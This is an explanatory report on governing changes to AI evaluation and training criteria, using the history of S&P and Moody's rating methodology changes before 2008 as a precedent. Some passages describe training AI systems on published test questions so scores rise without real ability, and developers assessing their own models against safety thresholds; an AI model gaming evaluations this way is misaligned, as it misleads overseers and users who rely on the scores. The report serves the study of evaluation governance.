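# Governing changes to the criteria used to evaluate and train AI, with lessons from credit rating methodologies

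## What are rating methodologies and AI evaluation criteria, and why does changing them matter?

A credit rating is a letter grade for the likelihood that a borrower will repay a debt. Credit rating agencies issue these grades using a methodology, which is a published set of rules, models and assumptions that the agencies also call criteria. In AI, criteria are the tests, scoring rules, thresholds, rubrics and behaviour specifications that developers and outside evaluators use to judge and train AI systems.

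The people who write rating methodologies and AI evaluation criteria can also change them. An edit counts as a criteria change if it could alter a grade, a score, a decision about a threshold or what training rewards. Such edits are often necessary because the things being assessed, such as mortgages and AI models, change. But editing the criteria is also an easy way to get a better grade, or avoid a worse one, without improving anything, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an edit was needed or was made for the sake of the grade. Rating agencies faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. They handled it badly in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and lawmakers then wrote rules about it.

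### What a rating is and who uses it

Most agencies use a scale that runs from AAA down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs subdivide the grades from AA to CCC, and one step on the resulting scale, such as from AA to AA-, is called a notch. Debt rated BBB- or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes the grades as relative opinions. The agency thinks a AA bond is less likely to default than a BBB bond, but it doesn't promise a particular default rate for either. Levin's *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010), from a US Senate hearing on the agencies' part in the crisis, used historical figures to put expected losses below 0.05% for AAA investments and below 1% for BBB.

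Investors use ratings to compare bonds and to set limits on what their funds may hold. Issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds, want high grades because a higher grade usually means a lower interest rate. Regulators gave the grades legal force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in 1975 to decide how much capital securities firms must hold against their bonds. It called the agencies whose grades counted "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs, a label that now means an agency registered with the SEC. Other rules tied banks' capital to ratings. Some pension funds could not hold bonds rated below BBB-, known as junk, so a one-notch downgrade from BBB- to BB+ made a bond ineligible for them.

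The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations, and most reportedly have, but reliance on ratings continued. When the Federal Reserve set up emergency corporate lending in 2020, it required investment-grade ratings from major NRSROs, the rating agencies registered with the SEC. Insurers still commonly use ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against their investments. NRSROs had about 2.1 million ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch accounted for 94% of them (SEC, 2025).

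The largest agencies use the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a security chooses the agency and pays for the rating. This lets the agency publish its ratings for free, but also gives it a reason to please the seller. The alternative is to charge subscribers, who are mostly investors. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* points out that this also creates a conflict of interest, since investors may want a rating to be high or low depending on what they own.

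### From a pool of loans to a letter

In an invented example, a bank sells 100 home loans of $100,000 each, $10 million in all, to a shell company. The company raises the money to buy them by selling three residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which pay investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. Each security is called a tranche and has its own rating and its own place in the order of repayment. Investors in the $8 million senior tranche are paid first, those in the $1.5 million middle tranche are paid next, and those in the $0.5 million junior tranche receive whatever remains.

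Losses fall on the tranches in the reverse order. If the pool loses $300,000, the junior investors bear all of it. The middle tranche loses money only once losses pass $500,000, or 5% of the pool, and the senior tranche only once they pass $2 million, or 20%. Each percentage is that tranche's credit enhancement, the share of the pool that can be lost before the tranche loses money.

The methodology determines how much credit enhancement each grade requires. An analyst enters data on every loan into a model, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The model estimates how many borrowers would default in downturns of differing severity, and how much of each bad loan the lender would recover. Suppose the agency assumes that the lender recovers half, so each default loses $50,000. For a BBB grade, the agency requires a tranche to survive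 a downturn in which 10 of the 100 borrowers default. The loss would be 10 × $50,000 = $500,000, so BBB requires 5% credit enhancement. For AAA, the tranche must survive a much worse downturn in which 40 borrowers default. The loss would be $2 million, so AAA requires 20%. The senior tranche gets its AAA and the middle tranche its BBB, each with exactly the credit enhancement it needs, because bankers can also read the criteria and size the tranches to fit.

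Now the agency decides that it has been too hopeful about the milder downturns, and changes two numbers.

| Grade | Defaults assumed, old criteria | Enhancement required, old criteria | Defaults assumed, new criteria | Enhancement required, new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 40 | 20% | 40 | 20% |
| BBB | 10 | 5% | 14 | 7% |
| BB | 6 | 3% | 10 | 5% |

The middle tranche still has 5% protection, but under the new criteria it is rated BB, three notches lower and below investment grade, even though no borrower has missed a payment. The size of the change is realistic. In July 2006, S&P revised its mortgage model so that BBB securities backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) needed 40% more protection, the same proportional increase as from 5% to 7%.

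Actual ratings involve more judgement than this. S&P's analysts also look at the legal structure of a deal and the timing of its cash flows, and a committee votes on the result. After the sale, the agency monitors and updates its ratings, which is called surveillance. When its criteria change, it has to decide whether to apply the new ones to old securities, which the table does not show. If it applies them only to new deals, two identical middle tranches can carry different grades, BBB for the one sold in June and BB for the one sold in August. S&P made that choice in 2006, and Levin found that Moody's did the same after tightening its own mortgage model.

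### Three kinds of AI criteria

A benchmark is a set of tasks together with a rule for turning results into a score. An often-cited example is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with a horizon of four hours should complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert four hours. The criteria include the hundred-odd tasks, the human timings, the software in which the agent runs and the statistical model that converts successes and failures into hours. Customers look at benchmark scores when choosing a model, forecasters and officials use them to judge how fast AI is progressing, and developers advertise them.

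Capability thresholds come from frontier safety frameworks, the policies that AI developers publish on severe risks. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or assessments. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons and another for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Assessing a model against a threshold gives a result closer to a yes or no than to a score, and the developer uses that result to decide what protections the model needs. Governments also rely on the frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

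The remaining criteria are used during training. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, scores a system's outputs against a rubric, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rubrics are often based on a behaviour specification, the developer's written account of how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The training process uses these criteria directly, and everyone who talks to the finished model depends on them, mostly without having seen a rubric.

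Suppose a rubric gives an answer one point for being correct and one for admitting doubt where doubt is due. If the developer deletes the second point, an answer that scored two now scores one, even though the answer hasn't changed. So far, this is like the middle tranche example. But changing a training criterion also changes later models. When the developer trains on the new scores, the next model admits doubt less often.

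### Four ways for criteria to change

The clearest kind of change is a published revision. In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon with version 1.1, which has more tasks and runs on different software. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had scores under the old version, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. Scoring the same systems under both old and new criteria, called dual scoring, shows how much of a difference comes from the criteria alone. Some of the other 19 models were no longer publicly available, so nobody could run them on the new tasks.

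In an unpublished departure, the practice changes but the published text does not. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade outlet, reported that SEC examiners had found one large rating agency and five smaller ones, all unnamed, not following their own methodologies. AI has at least one documented case, though a milder one. The first version of Anthropic's policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, but the company ran different tests without amending the policy. Anthropic disclosed this in October 2024, saying that the policy was ambiguous and the replacement tests were stronger. Both claims may be true, but until the disclosure, anyone relying only on the policy would have been wrong about which tests the models had taken.

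A delayed revision is harder to spot because the written criteria and actual practice still match, even though both are out of date. By the summer of 2005, S&P had rebuilt its model for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of other debts or securities, but it kept the new model on hold for more than a year. Levin, who was making a case against the agencies, read the internal emails as showing that S&P expected the new model to force downgrades. The same CDO may be rated differently before and after such a switch, and the agency chooses when to make it. A similar case in AI would be benchmark maintainers who know that the answers have leaked but wait until after a big product launch to replace the questions.

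Correcting an error can also change results. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and it found a mistake in the regularization, the part of the calculation that constrains the curve. METR (2026) reported in March that the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, enough to reduce a ten-hour horizon to eight. Earlier models' horizons changed less, so the correction also changed the apparent gap between old and new models. METR links this sensitivity to saturation, because choices in the analysis affect the result more as models reach the limit of what the task set can measure.

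The boundaries between the four are not sharp. An agency can know of an error and leave it uncorrected, and anyone who wants an easier test can describe the harder one as a mistake. Some cases are ambiguous even when everyone acts in good faith. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress referred to overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The company said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. But for a reader who had taken the threshold to mean researcher productivity, it had moved, probably upwards, since more productive researchers can still be short of computing power. Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy by July 2026, so such questions come up fairly often.

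### Why compare the two fields

Rating agencies and AI evaluators both reduce a mass of evidence to a grade, and most people who rely on the grade could not redo the work. The grader often has a financial stake in the result. For this reason, writers on AI have started to borrow from finance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may end up rubber-stamping, and cites financial auditing before 2008 as a precedent. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers a firm that sells a developer both training data and evaluations, and recommends something like the internal walls that financial firms must keep between divisions. Both arguments are about incentives, and there is a good deal of evidence from the rating industry on how far incentives affected actual ratings.

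The largest limit of the analogy is that a bond eventually pays or defaults, while a decision about whether a model crosses a capability threshold may never be tested. The SEC says there is no agreed way to measure the accuracy of ratings, but NRSROs must publish default rates for their grades every year, and the failure of a AAA security is public. If a developer decides that a model is too weak to help with a biological weapon and no attack follows, the decision may have been right, or the model may have been able to help but nobody asked it to.

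AI developers also often grade their own systems, whereas under the issuer-pays model the seller at least hires another firm. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said in the same notice that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Outside assessors exist, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, philanthropy and the AI companies generally fund them.

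Finally, a developer can train an AI system on published test questions. Some bankers reportedly did something related with credit ratings, reverse-engineering the agencies' models to find the cheapest pool of loans that would still get the grade they wanted. But a homeowner's ability to pay does not depend on whether the agency has published its formula. An AI system trained on the questions can score higher with little or no gain in the ability they were supposed to measure, so publishing a benchmark in full can ruin it.

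## How did rating agencies change their methodologies before the 2008 crisis?

S&P and Moody's changed their methodologies many times in the years before the crisis, and the evidence of how they did it is unusually good. S&P settled a case with the US Department of Justice in 2015, as did Moody's in 2017, and each firm agreed to a written statement of facts. The SEC investigated a further case at Moody's, and a Senate subcommittee published testimony from former employees and hundreds of pages of internal documents. The agreed statements are the strongest evidence, because a company's lawyers have good reason to keep damaging facts out of them. The internal documents are real, but Senate investigators chose which ones to publish, and some of the former employees who testified were unhappy with their firms when they left.

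### S&P's delayed CDO model

In 2004 S&P was updating CDO Evaluator, the model it used to rate CDOs, to a version staff called E3. The new version would rate both cash CDOs, which owned the bonds or loans behind them, and synthetic CDOs, whose investors in effect sold insurance on bonds the CDO did not own. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* for the S&P settlement, the head of S&P's global CDO group set two goals for the update. It should have little effect on cash CDOs below investment grade, to avoid hurting that business. It should also raise the ratings of investment-grade deals by two to three notches, so that S&P could win more of the synthetic market.

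These are odd goals for a model of default risk, because they fix the results before anyone has done the analysis. The old model may well have been too harsh on synthetic CDOs, and the agreed facts don't settle that, but the reason for the target was market share. The group head and, by his account, the managing director for cash CDOs also resisted changes proposed by a senior analyst because they believed the changes would cost S&P business. In May 2004 the group head told the group to start testing his own table of default assumptions on customers, and he later acknowledged that he did this partly for business reasons. S&P never adopted the table.

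S&P planned to release E3 some time after 11 July 2005 and sent details to investment banks beforehand. One bank was unhappy because S&P's old version had given the best ratings of the three big agencies for CDOs built from certain lower-rated assets, and E3 would remove that advantage. S&P wouldn't make up the loss with high-quality deals, because Moody's and Fitch could already give those better ratings than E3 would. On 20 July the managing director of the CDO group told her superior that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release while it looked for ways to deal with such results.

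Banks know the deals and can spot mistakes, so asking them for comments is not improper in itself. But according to a summary by S&P's own staff, this bank complained about how E3 compared with competitors' models, not about whether it predicted defaults correctly.

S&P also had to decide what to do about the CDOs it had already rated. Emails in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a volume of exhibits from its hearing on the agencies, show that staff worried from June 2005 onwards about how E3 would affect existing ratings. Their solution was a tolerance band. S&P would run each old deal through a low and a high version of E3 and check whether the old model's result was close enough. If it was, the arranger would not have to do anything more.

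Tolerance bands have some justification, since two reasonable models never agree exactly and frequent small rating changes would be a nuisance to investors. But investors needed to know which model was behind a rating, and S&P's own employees complained that the firm was not open enough about this. One firm reportedly lost interest in a deal after S&P confirmed on a call that it was using the old methodology to rate it. Bankers also saw room to negotiate, and in February 2006 a Citigroup banker told S&P that he would happily comply with the new assumptions if his deal passed, and would ask for an exception if it failed.

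### The mortgage model that S&P never used

Frank Raiter ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 until he retired in 2005. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010) describes a delay in updating S&P's mortgage model, LEVELS. S&P built the 1996 version on the records of about 250,000 loans, and the version introduced in late 2002 or early 2003 used about 650,000. By then, the analysts had also collected data on about 2.8 million loans for the next version.

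By early 2004, a preliminary analysis of the larger set of 2.8 million loans suggested that the model in use was underestimating the risk of some subprime loans and some Alt-A loans, a category between prime and subprime. S&P made no adjustment until March 2005. As far as Raiter knew, it never used a model built on the larger set.

Raiter blamed a lack of funding. His group asked for money to develop the new model in its 2003, 2004 and 2005 budgets, and senior management refused each time without giving a reason. The group's revenue had grown tenfold in a decade, so S&P was not short of money. Raiter did not think market share was a problem either, because the group already rated 92% to 96% of the market. If he is right, an agency can let its criteria become outdated even without pressure from bankers.

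However, one S&P email doesn't fit this account well. In March 2005 an employee complained that version 6.0 of LEVELS could have been released months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share. The two explanations may both be true, since a firm with 95% of a market has a lot to lose, and the analysts who were massaging the numbers weren't available for other work.

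Raiter also believed that if S&P had adopted the larger model by early 2005, deals containing the worst loans would have become unprofitable, and that lenders might then have stopped making those loans. He knew the model as well as anyone, but he was guessing what other people would have done, and bankers could have taken at least some of those deals to Moody's and Fitch.

### New criteria for new deals only

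S&P tightened its LEVELS model in July 2006 but applied the change only to new deals. Moody's had a written policy of not re-evaluating every affected rating after a methodology change.

The agencies had some respectable reasons for not reviewing every old deal under new criteria. One was a lack of staff. An S&P employee wrote in a March 2006 email that he had heard Moody's officially reviewed old deals this way, but had too few people to review thousands of them and concentrated on the riskiest. A better reason is that surveillance can use information that a model for new deals doesn't have. If borrowers have been paying for five years, their payment record is probably more useful to an analyst than a revised forecast. This argument is weakest for the securities where it mattered most, those sold a few months before the July 2006 change. They had hardly any payment record, and their loans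 were often of the same kind that had led S&P to revise the model.

Raiter, however, said the resistance to re-rating came from S&P's upper management, which worried that ratings would become more volatile and that the company might lose revenue. The surveillance group used its own criteria, and its manager refused to use the rating model to review outstanding bonds. Raiter had left before the July 2006 decision, so his account is evidence of S&P's usual practice but not of that decision.

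When old criteria remain in use, issuers will ask for them. In May 2007 a Morgan Stanley banker sent Moody's a list of transactions that were in preparation but had not yet closed, and thanked the agency for its willingness to rate them under the old methodology. By then the use of old criteria had expanded from leaving existing ratings unchanged to issuing new ones under criteria that had been replaced.

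The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that retesting in 2006 would have produced a significant number of downgrades and an early warning to the market. The downgrades seem very likely, given the size of the change, but it is harder to say how investors would have responded to the warning.

### How the corrections arrived all at once

S&P's surveillance staff did not need a new model to see trouble coming. The Department of Justice set out the sequence in the facts that S&P agreed to:

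- In November 2006 the head of mortgage surveillance sent colleagues a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, severely delinquent loans already equalled at least a quarter of the credit enhancement for the lowest-rated class.
- In January 2007 her group discussed a deflating housing bubble. According to the minutes, securities rated A and below were in trouble in 80% of deals.
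- On 7 February staff recommended putting tranches from about 30 deals on CreditWatch Negative, S&P's public notice of a possible downgrade, and tranches from about 20 more on a private watch list.
- On 12 February a committee that included members of the group rating new deals put just 18 tranches, from 11 deals, on CreditWatch.
- In June the surveillance heads reported that analysts had re-run all 18,000 subprime ratings issued since 1996. In the tranches rated BBB or lower, severe delinquencies on average exceeded the credit support available.
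- On 29 June S&P decided to speed up a revision of its surveillance criteria, expecting large-scale downgrades to follow.

Accounts differ on why the committee cut the February list. The head of surveillance wrote immediately afterwards that she was fine with the outcome, but several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives stopped her from downgrading because they feared the effect on business. The agenda for the 7 February meeting gives some support to the colleagues' account, since it required rating actions to wait until staff had discussed and understood their effect on the structured finance business. A manager also said the head of criteria had told him that the executive in charge of structured finance personally decided on "incremental downgrades" only. This secondhand account is weaker evidence than the agenda.

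The June re-run also suggests that S&P could review all its existing subprime ratings once it decided to, although comparing delinquencies with credit support is cruder than running every loan through a model.

On 10 July 2007 S&P put 612 classes of subprime securities, with an original value of about $7.3 billion, on CreditWatch. It also announced that it would assume larger and earlier losses on bad loans and require more credit enhancement for new deals. Large-scale downgrades began two days later. Within days of S&P's announcement, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities with an original value of $5.2 billion. The agencies had still been giving investment-grade ratings to mortgage bonds and CDOs, and the Center for Public Integrity counted more than 2,000 such ratings in the first two weeks of July.

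More downgrades followed, including S&P's downgrades of more than 6,300 subprime mortgage securities and 1,900 CDO securities on one day in January 2008. By February 2010, according to figures Levin presented at the Senate hearing, 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 had fallen to junk, as had 91% of those from 2007.

The Senate subcommittee's final report in 2011 called the mass downgrades the immediate trigger of the financial crisis, perhaps more than any other single event (Insurance Journal, 2011). "Trigger" seems fair, because the downgrades did not cause homeowners to miss payments and the losses were coming regardless. But many investors could not hold junk-rated securities, so when the agencies made a year or more of postponed corrections together, those investors had to sell at about the same time, in a market with few buyers. If the agencies had retested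 their ratings along the way, the sales might have been spread over a longer period.

The old mortgage ratings also fed into new CDO ratings. From 7 February to 10 July 2007, S&P kept rating CDOs backed largely by subprime securities without adjusting its CDO criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's business line that rated subprime CDOs, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations under oath that something similar happened there that September. He said he learned that Moody's was about to downgrade 2006 subprime bonds severely, while his group was still rating new CDOs using the bonds' old ratings. He believed that rating CDOs this way would be securities fraud. He said his manager did nothing, so he went to someone more senior, and on 21 September Moody's announced a procedure for marking down such bonds when they went into CDOs.

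### What S&P conceded

S&P agreed to the facts about E3's goals and release, the February 2007 committee and the CDO ratings that followed, but the government had alleged more. Delery said in *Remarks for Acting Associate Attorney General Stuart Delery Press Conference Announcing Settlement* that the Justice Department brought the case because S&P had committed fraud, and that the admissions proved the department right. The agreed statement does not contain the word "fraud". Delery also said S&P had admitted that relevant people knew many of the mortgages were likely to default. The statement says instead that analysts' reports indicated that large numbers of negative rating actions were coming, and that senior managers expected them after 29 June.

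S&P paid what was then the largest penalty recovered from a rating agency. It also withdrew its claim that the government had sued to retaliate for S&P's 2011 downgrade of the United States, and acknowledged that the documents it had obtained did not support the claim.

The firm told Congress in 2007 that its ratings had been bad because historical data had turned out to be less useful than in the past. This explanation has some merit, since nobody had long records on the new kinds of mortgage. But it is weaker if Raiter is right that the firm had 2.8 million loans on file and chose not to pay for the model.

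### Moody's unpublished Aaa standard

Moody's grades are meant to reflect expected loss, which combines the chance that a security defaults with the share of the money investors would then lose. Since 1989 Moody's had used a table of the maximum expected loss for each grade, which it published. Aaa, its spelling of AAA, had the strictest limit, and the next grade down was Aa1.

In March 2004 an internal memo warned executives that Moody's might be unable to compete in synthetic CDOs with its current Aaa standard. A month later Moody's structured finance credit committee approved a looser one. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* for the Moody's settlement, analysts could now give a synthetic CDO tranche Aaa if its expected loss was below the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the Aaa and Aa1 limits. With invented limits of $1 of expected loss per $100,000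 for Aaa and $9 for Aa1, the geometric mean is √(1 × 9) = $3, so a tranche with an expected loss of $2 would fail the published Aaa test but pass the one Moody's was using.

The committee had an analytical argument for the new standard. Its members thought the Aaa limit was extraordinarily strict compared with the limits for other grades and with the rate at which Aaa companies had defaulted. According to the minutes, the new standard was ad hoc but seemed justified, and Moody's would make "no formal announcement" of it. The committee may have been right, but publishing the revision with the default data would have let investors judge for themselves.

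Moody's then built the looser limit into CDOROM, a rating model that it released publicly, where outside users could not easily have noticed it. By 2005 Moody's had extended the practice to cash flow CDOs, and many arrangers and issuers knew about it. They could size their tranches to the standard Moody's was actually applying, while investors who read its publications saw only the old one.

Meanwhile, an internal team was studying whether to change the published table. The committee conditionally accepted the team's proposals but rejected them after further review. The rejection left in place a known inconsistency that the new table would have fixed. Moody's models discounted future losses to present value but the table did not, so high interest rates made good ratings easier to get. One analyst estimated that the effect was at most one notch over ten years.

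The committee had kept the official limits, but in May 2006 it voted to let each structured finance group choose between the published limit, the geometric mean and the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean was the loosest of the three ($5 in the invented example). Moody's did not publish this decision either, although less than a year earlier it had promised in a code of conduct to announce material changes to its methodologies.

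When Moody's removed the geometric mean from CDOROM in 2010, it described the outputs as about half a notch more conservative at the Aaa level. That difference was much smaller than the other errors in CDO ratings, but Moody's analysts thought it worth correcting for. From May 2007, when they rated CDOs made out of other CDOs, they assumed a higher chance of default for the underlying Aaa tranches. They did this because they knew Moody's had rated some of those tranches to the looser limit, a warning that investors in the tranches did not have.

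Moody's also returned to the old standard without telling investors or the public. It stopped using the geometric mean in November 2008, after the mass downgrades. In August 2009 a manager remarked that the original change would be difficult to explain. Moody's did not mention it in the 2010 announcement about CDOROM.

Moody's also changed its correlation assumptions, which govern how likely a CDO's assets are to default together. It tested this change with something like dual scoring, running four CDOs under both the old and new assumptions. Under the new ones, expected losses were lower for the two CDOs made up of mortgage securities, about the same for a mixed CDO, and higher for a CDO of other CDOs. In 2005 Moody's told the market that its new framework would better capture the growing concentration of CDOs in a single sector, mainly mortgage securities. But in its own test, the concentrated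 mortgage CDOs had become easier to rate highly. Four CDOs are a tiny sample, but the result warranted further study.

### The tool that copied old ratings

The method Moody's published in 1996 for rating mortgage securities also involved calculating the expected loss of each tranche. In 2001 its analysts stopped doing this for tranches below Aaa and began using an internal "tranching tool". The tool took two figures from the rating committee, the expected loss of the whole pool and the credit enhancement needed for an Aaa rating, and used simple arithmetic to calculate the enhancement needed for lower ratings. Moody's had designed it to reproduce the ratings the earlier model would have given.

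The shortcut didn't account for the size of each tranche. Suppose the pool of home loans from the earlier example loses $600,000. That is $100,000 more than the junior tranche can absorb, so the $1.5 million middle tranche loses about 7% of its value. If the bank had made that tranche only $100,000 thick, its investors would have lost everything. Both versions start losing money at the same point, so their chance of default is the same, but the thin one has a far higher expected loss. Moody's added internal rules requiring more protection for thin tranches, but those rules didn't involve calculating the expected loss either.

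Another shortcut set the enhancement for a B2 rating, a low speculative grade, equal to the pool's expected loss. In January 2007 an internal memo told staff that this was incorrect, that the topic was sensitive, and that they should avoid describing the B2 figure as the expected loss. In September 2006, at an event to introduce its new subprime model, Moody's had told the public that the model included a tranching tool that matched expected losses to the agency's guidelines.

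From 2006, managers at Moody's met regularly to discuss restoring a proper expected-loss calculation. One aim was to keep enhancement levels roughly where they were, so the method was again being designed partly to produce a chosen result. In October 2007, a senior manager reported that a colleague's preliminary estimate put the ratings "4 notches off". Moody's did not publish a comprehensive new mortgage methodology until December 2008.

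Copying old ratings can be harmless if the old model was right and conditions stay the same, but mortgages changed a great deal after 2001. An agency that has stopped calculating the quantity it says it measures cannot easily tell when the copied ratings are wrong.

### Moody's answer

In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to the federal government, 21 states and the District of Columbia, including a federal penalty of $437.5 million. In its settlement agreement with the Department of Justice, Moody's acknowledged the statement of facts, which covers the Aaa standard and the tranching tool. Moody's (2017) stressed that the settlement contained no finding that it had broken the law and no admission of liability, and that it stood behind the integrity of its ratings and methodologies.

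The head of the Justice Department's civil division described the same facts more bluntly in *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's*, saying that investors had naturally expected Moody's to follow its own published methods. Moody's can consistently maintain that it broke no law, but the facts it acknowledged are hard to reconcile with standing behind its processes of 2004 to 2008.

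### The CPDO error

In the summer of 2006 Moody's built a model for a new product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). A CPDO was a company that aimed to pay investors a high return for ten years by selling insurance on indices of corporate debt, using leverage that magnified its gains and losses. Moody's rated the first one Aaa in September 2006 and had rated notes from twelve CPDOs by the end of the year.

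In January 2007 an investment bank's model and Moody's model gave different results for a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). A Moody's analyst in New York investigated and found an unintentional coding error in Moody's model. According to the SEC (2010), the error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve issuers, whose notes had a face value of just under $1 billion.

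Moody's rating committee had to choose between admitting the error in its model and keeping the ratings. On 24 January, one member wrote to the chair that the risk to Moody's reputation was so important that he would rather choose lenient but defensible assumptions, to minimise the effect on ratings, than let anyone suspect a bug in the model. Moody's corrected the code on 12 February but left the ratings unchanged.

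On 27 April the committee voted not to downgrade. The notes were performing well, so a downgrade would have had no obvious justification unless Moody's also announced the error. The members considered the bad publicity Moody's was already getting in Europe over another methodology, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and their wish not to prove a competitor right. This broke Moody's own rules, which required committees to consider only analytical factors and never to hold back a rating action because of its effect on Moody's or anyone else. Two months later, Moody's included those rules in its application to register as an NRSRO. The executive who certified the application did not know what the committee had done.

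In January 2008 the committee began to downgrade the notes, citing market conditions that had arisen since its April vote but not mentioning the error. The *Financial Times*, which had obtained internal documents, made the error public on 20 May. Moody's opened an investigation after reporters called. On 1 July it acknowledged that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and it later dismissed three managers, including the head of the group.

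This case is the hardest of these to interpret charitably, because everyone involved knew that the old output was wrong and roughly by how much. The SEC concluded that the committee's members had believed they could break the firm's procedures without detection, and the breach went undetected until the newspaper called. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because the committee had met in Europe and the banks had marketed the notes there, and it was unsure that American law at the time covered conduct abroad.

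## How much did conflicts of interest drive those changes?

Emails and agreed facts show that managers at S&P and Moody's worried about market share when they set criteria. They don't show how often this worry changed a rating, or how much it mattered compared with bad data and bad models. Economists who studied the ratings of thousands of securities have fairly good evidence that both agencies stretched their CDO ratings to win business. The evidence from corporate bonds is disputed, and nobody has worked out how much of the damage would have happened without the conflicts of interest.

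### How a strict methodology loses business

A bank arranging a CDO could use the agencies' rating software for free, so it often knew roughly what ratings to expect before it asked for any. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how the bank then sent a proposed deal to one or more agencies and discussed the assumptions with their analysts. If it couldn't get the ratings it wanted, it could change the deal, or pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. Investors would not learn about the rating it had turned down.

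The bank could also tell one agency's analysts what a rival had indicated. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) cite testimony that two former Moody's managers gave to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky said he could refuse only one particularly questionable deal while he ran the subprime CDO group, and the banker still got two AAA ratings for it by bringing in another agency. Gary Witt said underwriters readily threatened to drop an agency to make it give way.

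The same thing can happen without threats. In the earlier example of a $10 million pool of home loans, the agency required 20% credit enhancement for AAA, so the bank could sell $8 million of AAA securities. If another agency requires only 18%, the bank can sell $8.2 million and will probably hire that agency instead. The stricter agency loses the fee, and it may not know whether its own model is too strict or its rival's is too lenient. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (Patterson, 2014) argues that this competition is working as it should for the customers who pay, since issuers want higher ratings rather than more accurate ones.

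Most CDOs had ratings from both S&P and Moody's, which made the pressure worse. A bank that wanted AAA from both had to size the tranche to satisfy the stricter agency or persuade that agency to loosen its requirements. Banks had a financial reason to get both ratings, since Griffin and colleagues estimate that investors accepted a yield about 0.04 percentage points lower on AAA tranches when both agencies had rated the deal. On an average $547 million of AAA securities, that would save about $1.5 million in interest over seven years (0.0004 × 7 × $547 million), while the typical fee for rating a deal of that size was about $500,000.

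### Shopping and catering

Economists distinguish two ways this can inflate ratings. In rating shopping, every agency gives its honest opinion and the issuer publishes only the highest ratings. In rating catering, an agency raises its rating to win the issuer's business.

In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp modelled ratings shopping with agencies that always report what they believe and whose estimates are right on average. Suppose two agencies each rate a security one notch too high or one notch too low, independently and with equal chances, and the issuer publishes only the higher rating. The published rating is one notch too low only when both agencies are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and one notch too high otherwise, so its average error is ¾ − ¼ = half a notch upwards. If the security is more complex and the agencies' errors are two notches each way, the average error doubles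 to a full notch. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore expect more inflation in complex securities. Adding a third agency also makes the inflation worse. Investors who know how many agencies the issuer approached can correct for the selection, so disclosing that number would mostly solve the problem.

In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's 2012 model, some investors take ratings at face value, and an agency may knowingly give a bad security a good rating. The agency weighs the fee against the future profits it will lose if investors find out. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fee is $500,000, the agency expects $20 million in future profits, and the chance of getting caught is 4%. Inflating the rating has an expected cost of 4% × $20 million = $800,000, which is more than the fee, so the agency rates honestly. If a new competitor halves the future profits, the expected cost falls to $400,000 and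 the agency inflates the rating. A boom has a similar effect, because few securities default and the agency is less likely to get caught.

Shopping can inflate published ratings without any agency changing its criteria, although over time it will send business to the agency with the most lenient criteria. Catering requires an agency to loosen its criteria or depart from them, and disclosing which agencies the issuer approached would not stop it. In practice the two go together, since an agency has a reason to cater only if issuers can shop.

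### CDO ratings that departed from the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang collected data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and rated by one large agency, which their later work identifies as S&P. For each CDO, they compared the share that S&P's main model allowed to be AAA with the share S&P actually rated AAA. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and the average difference was 12.1 percentage points.

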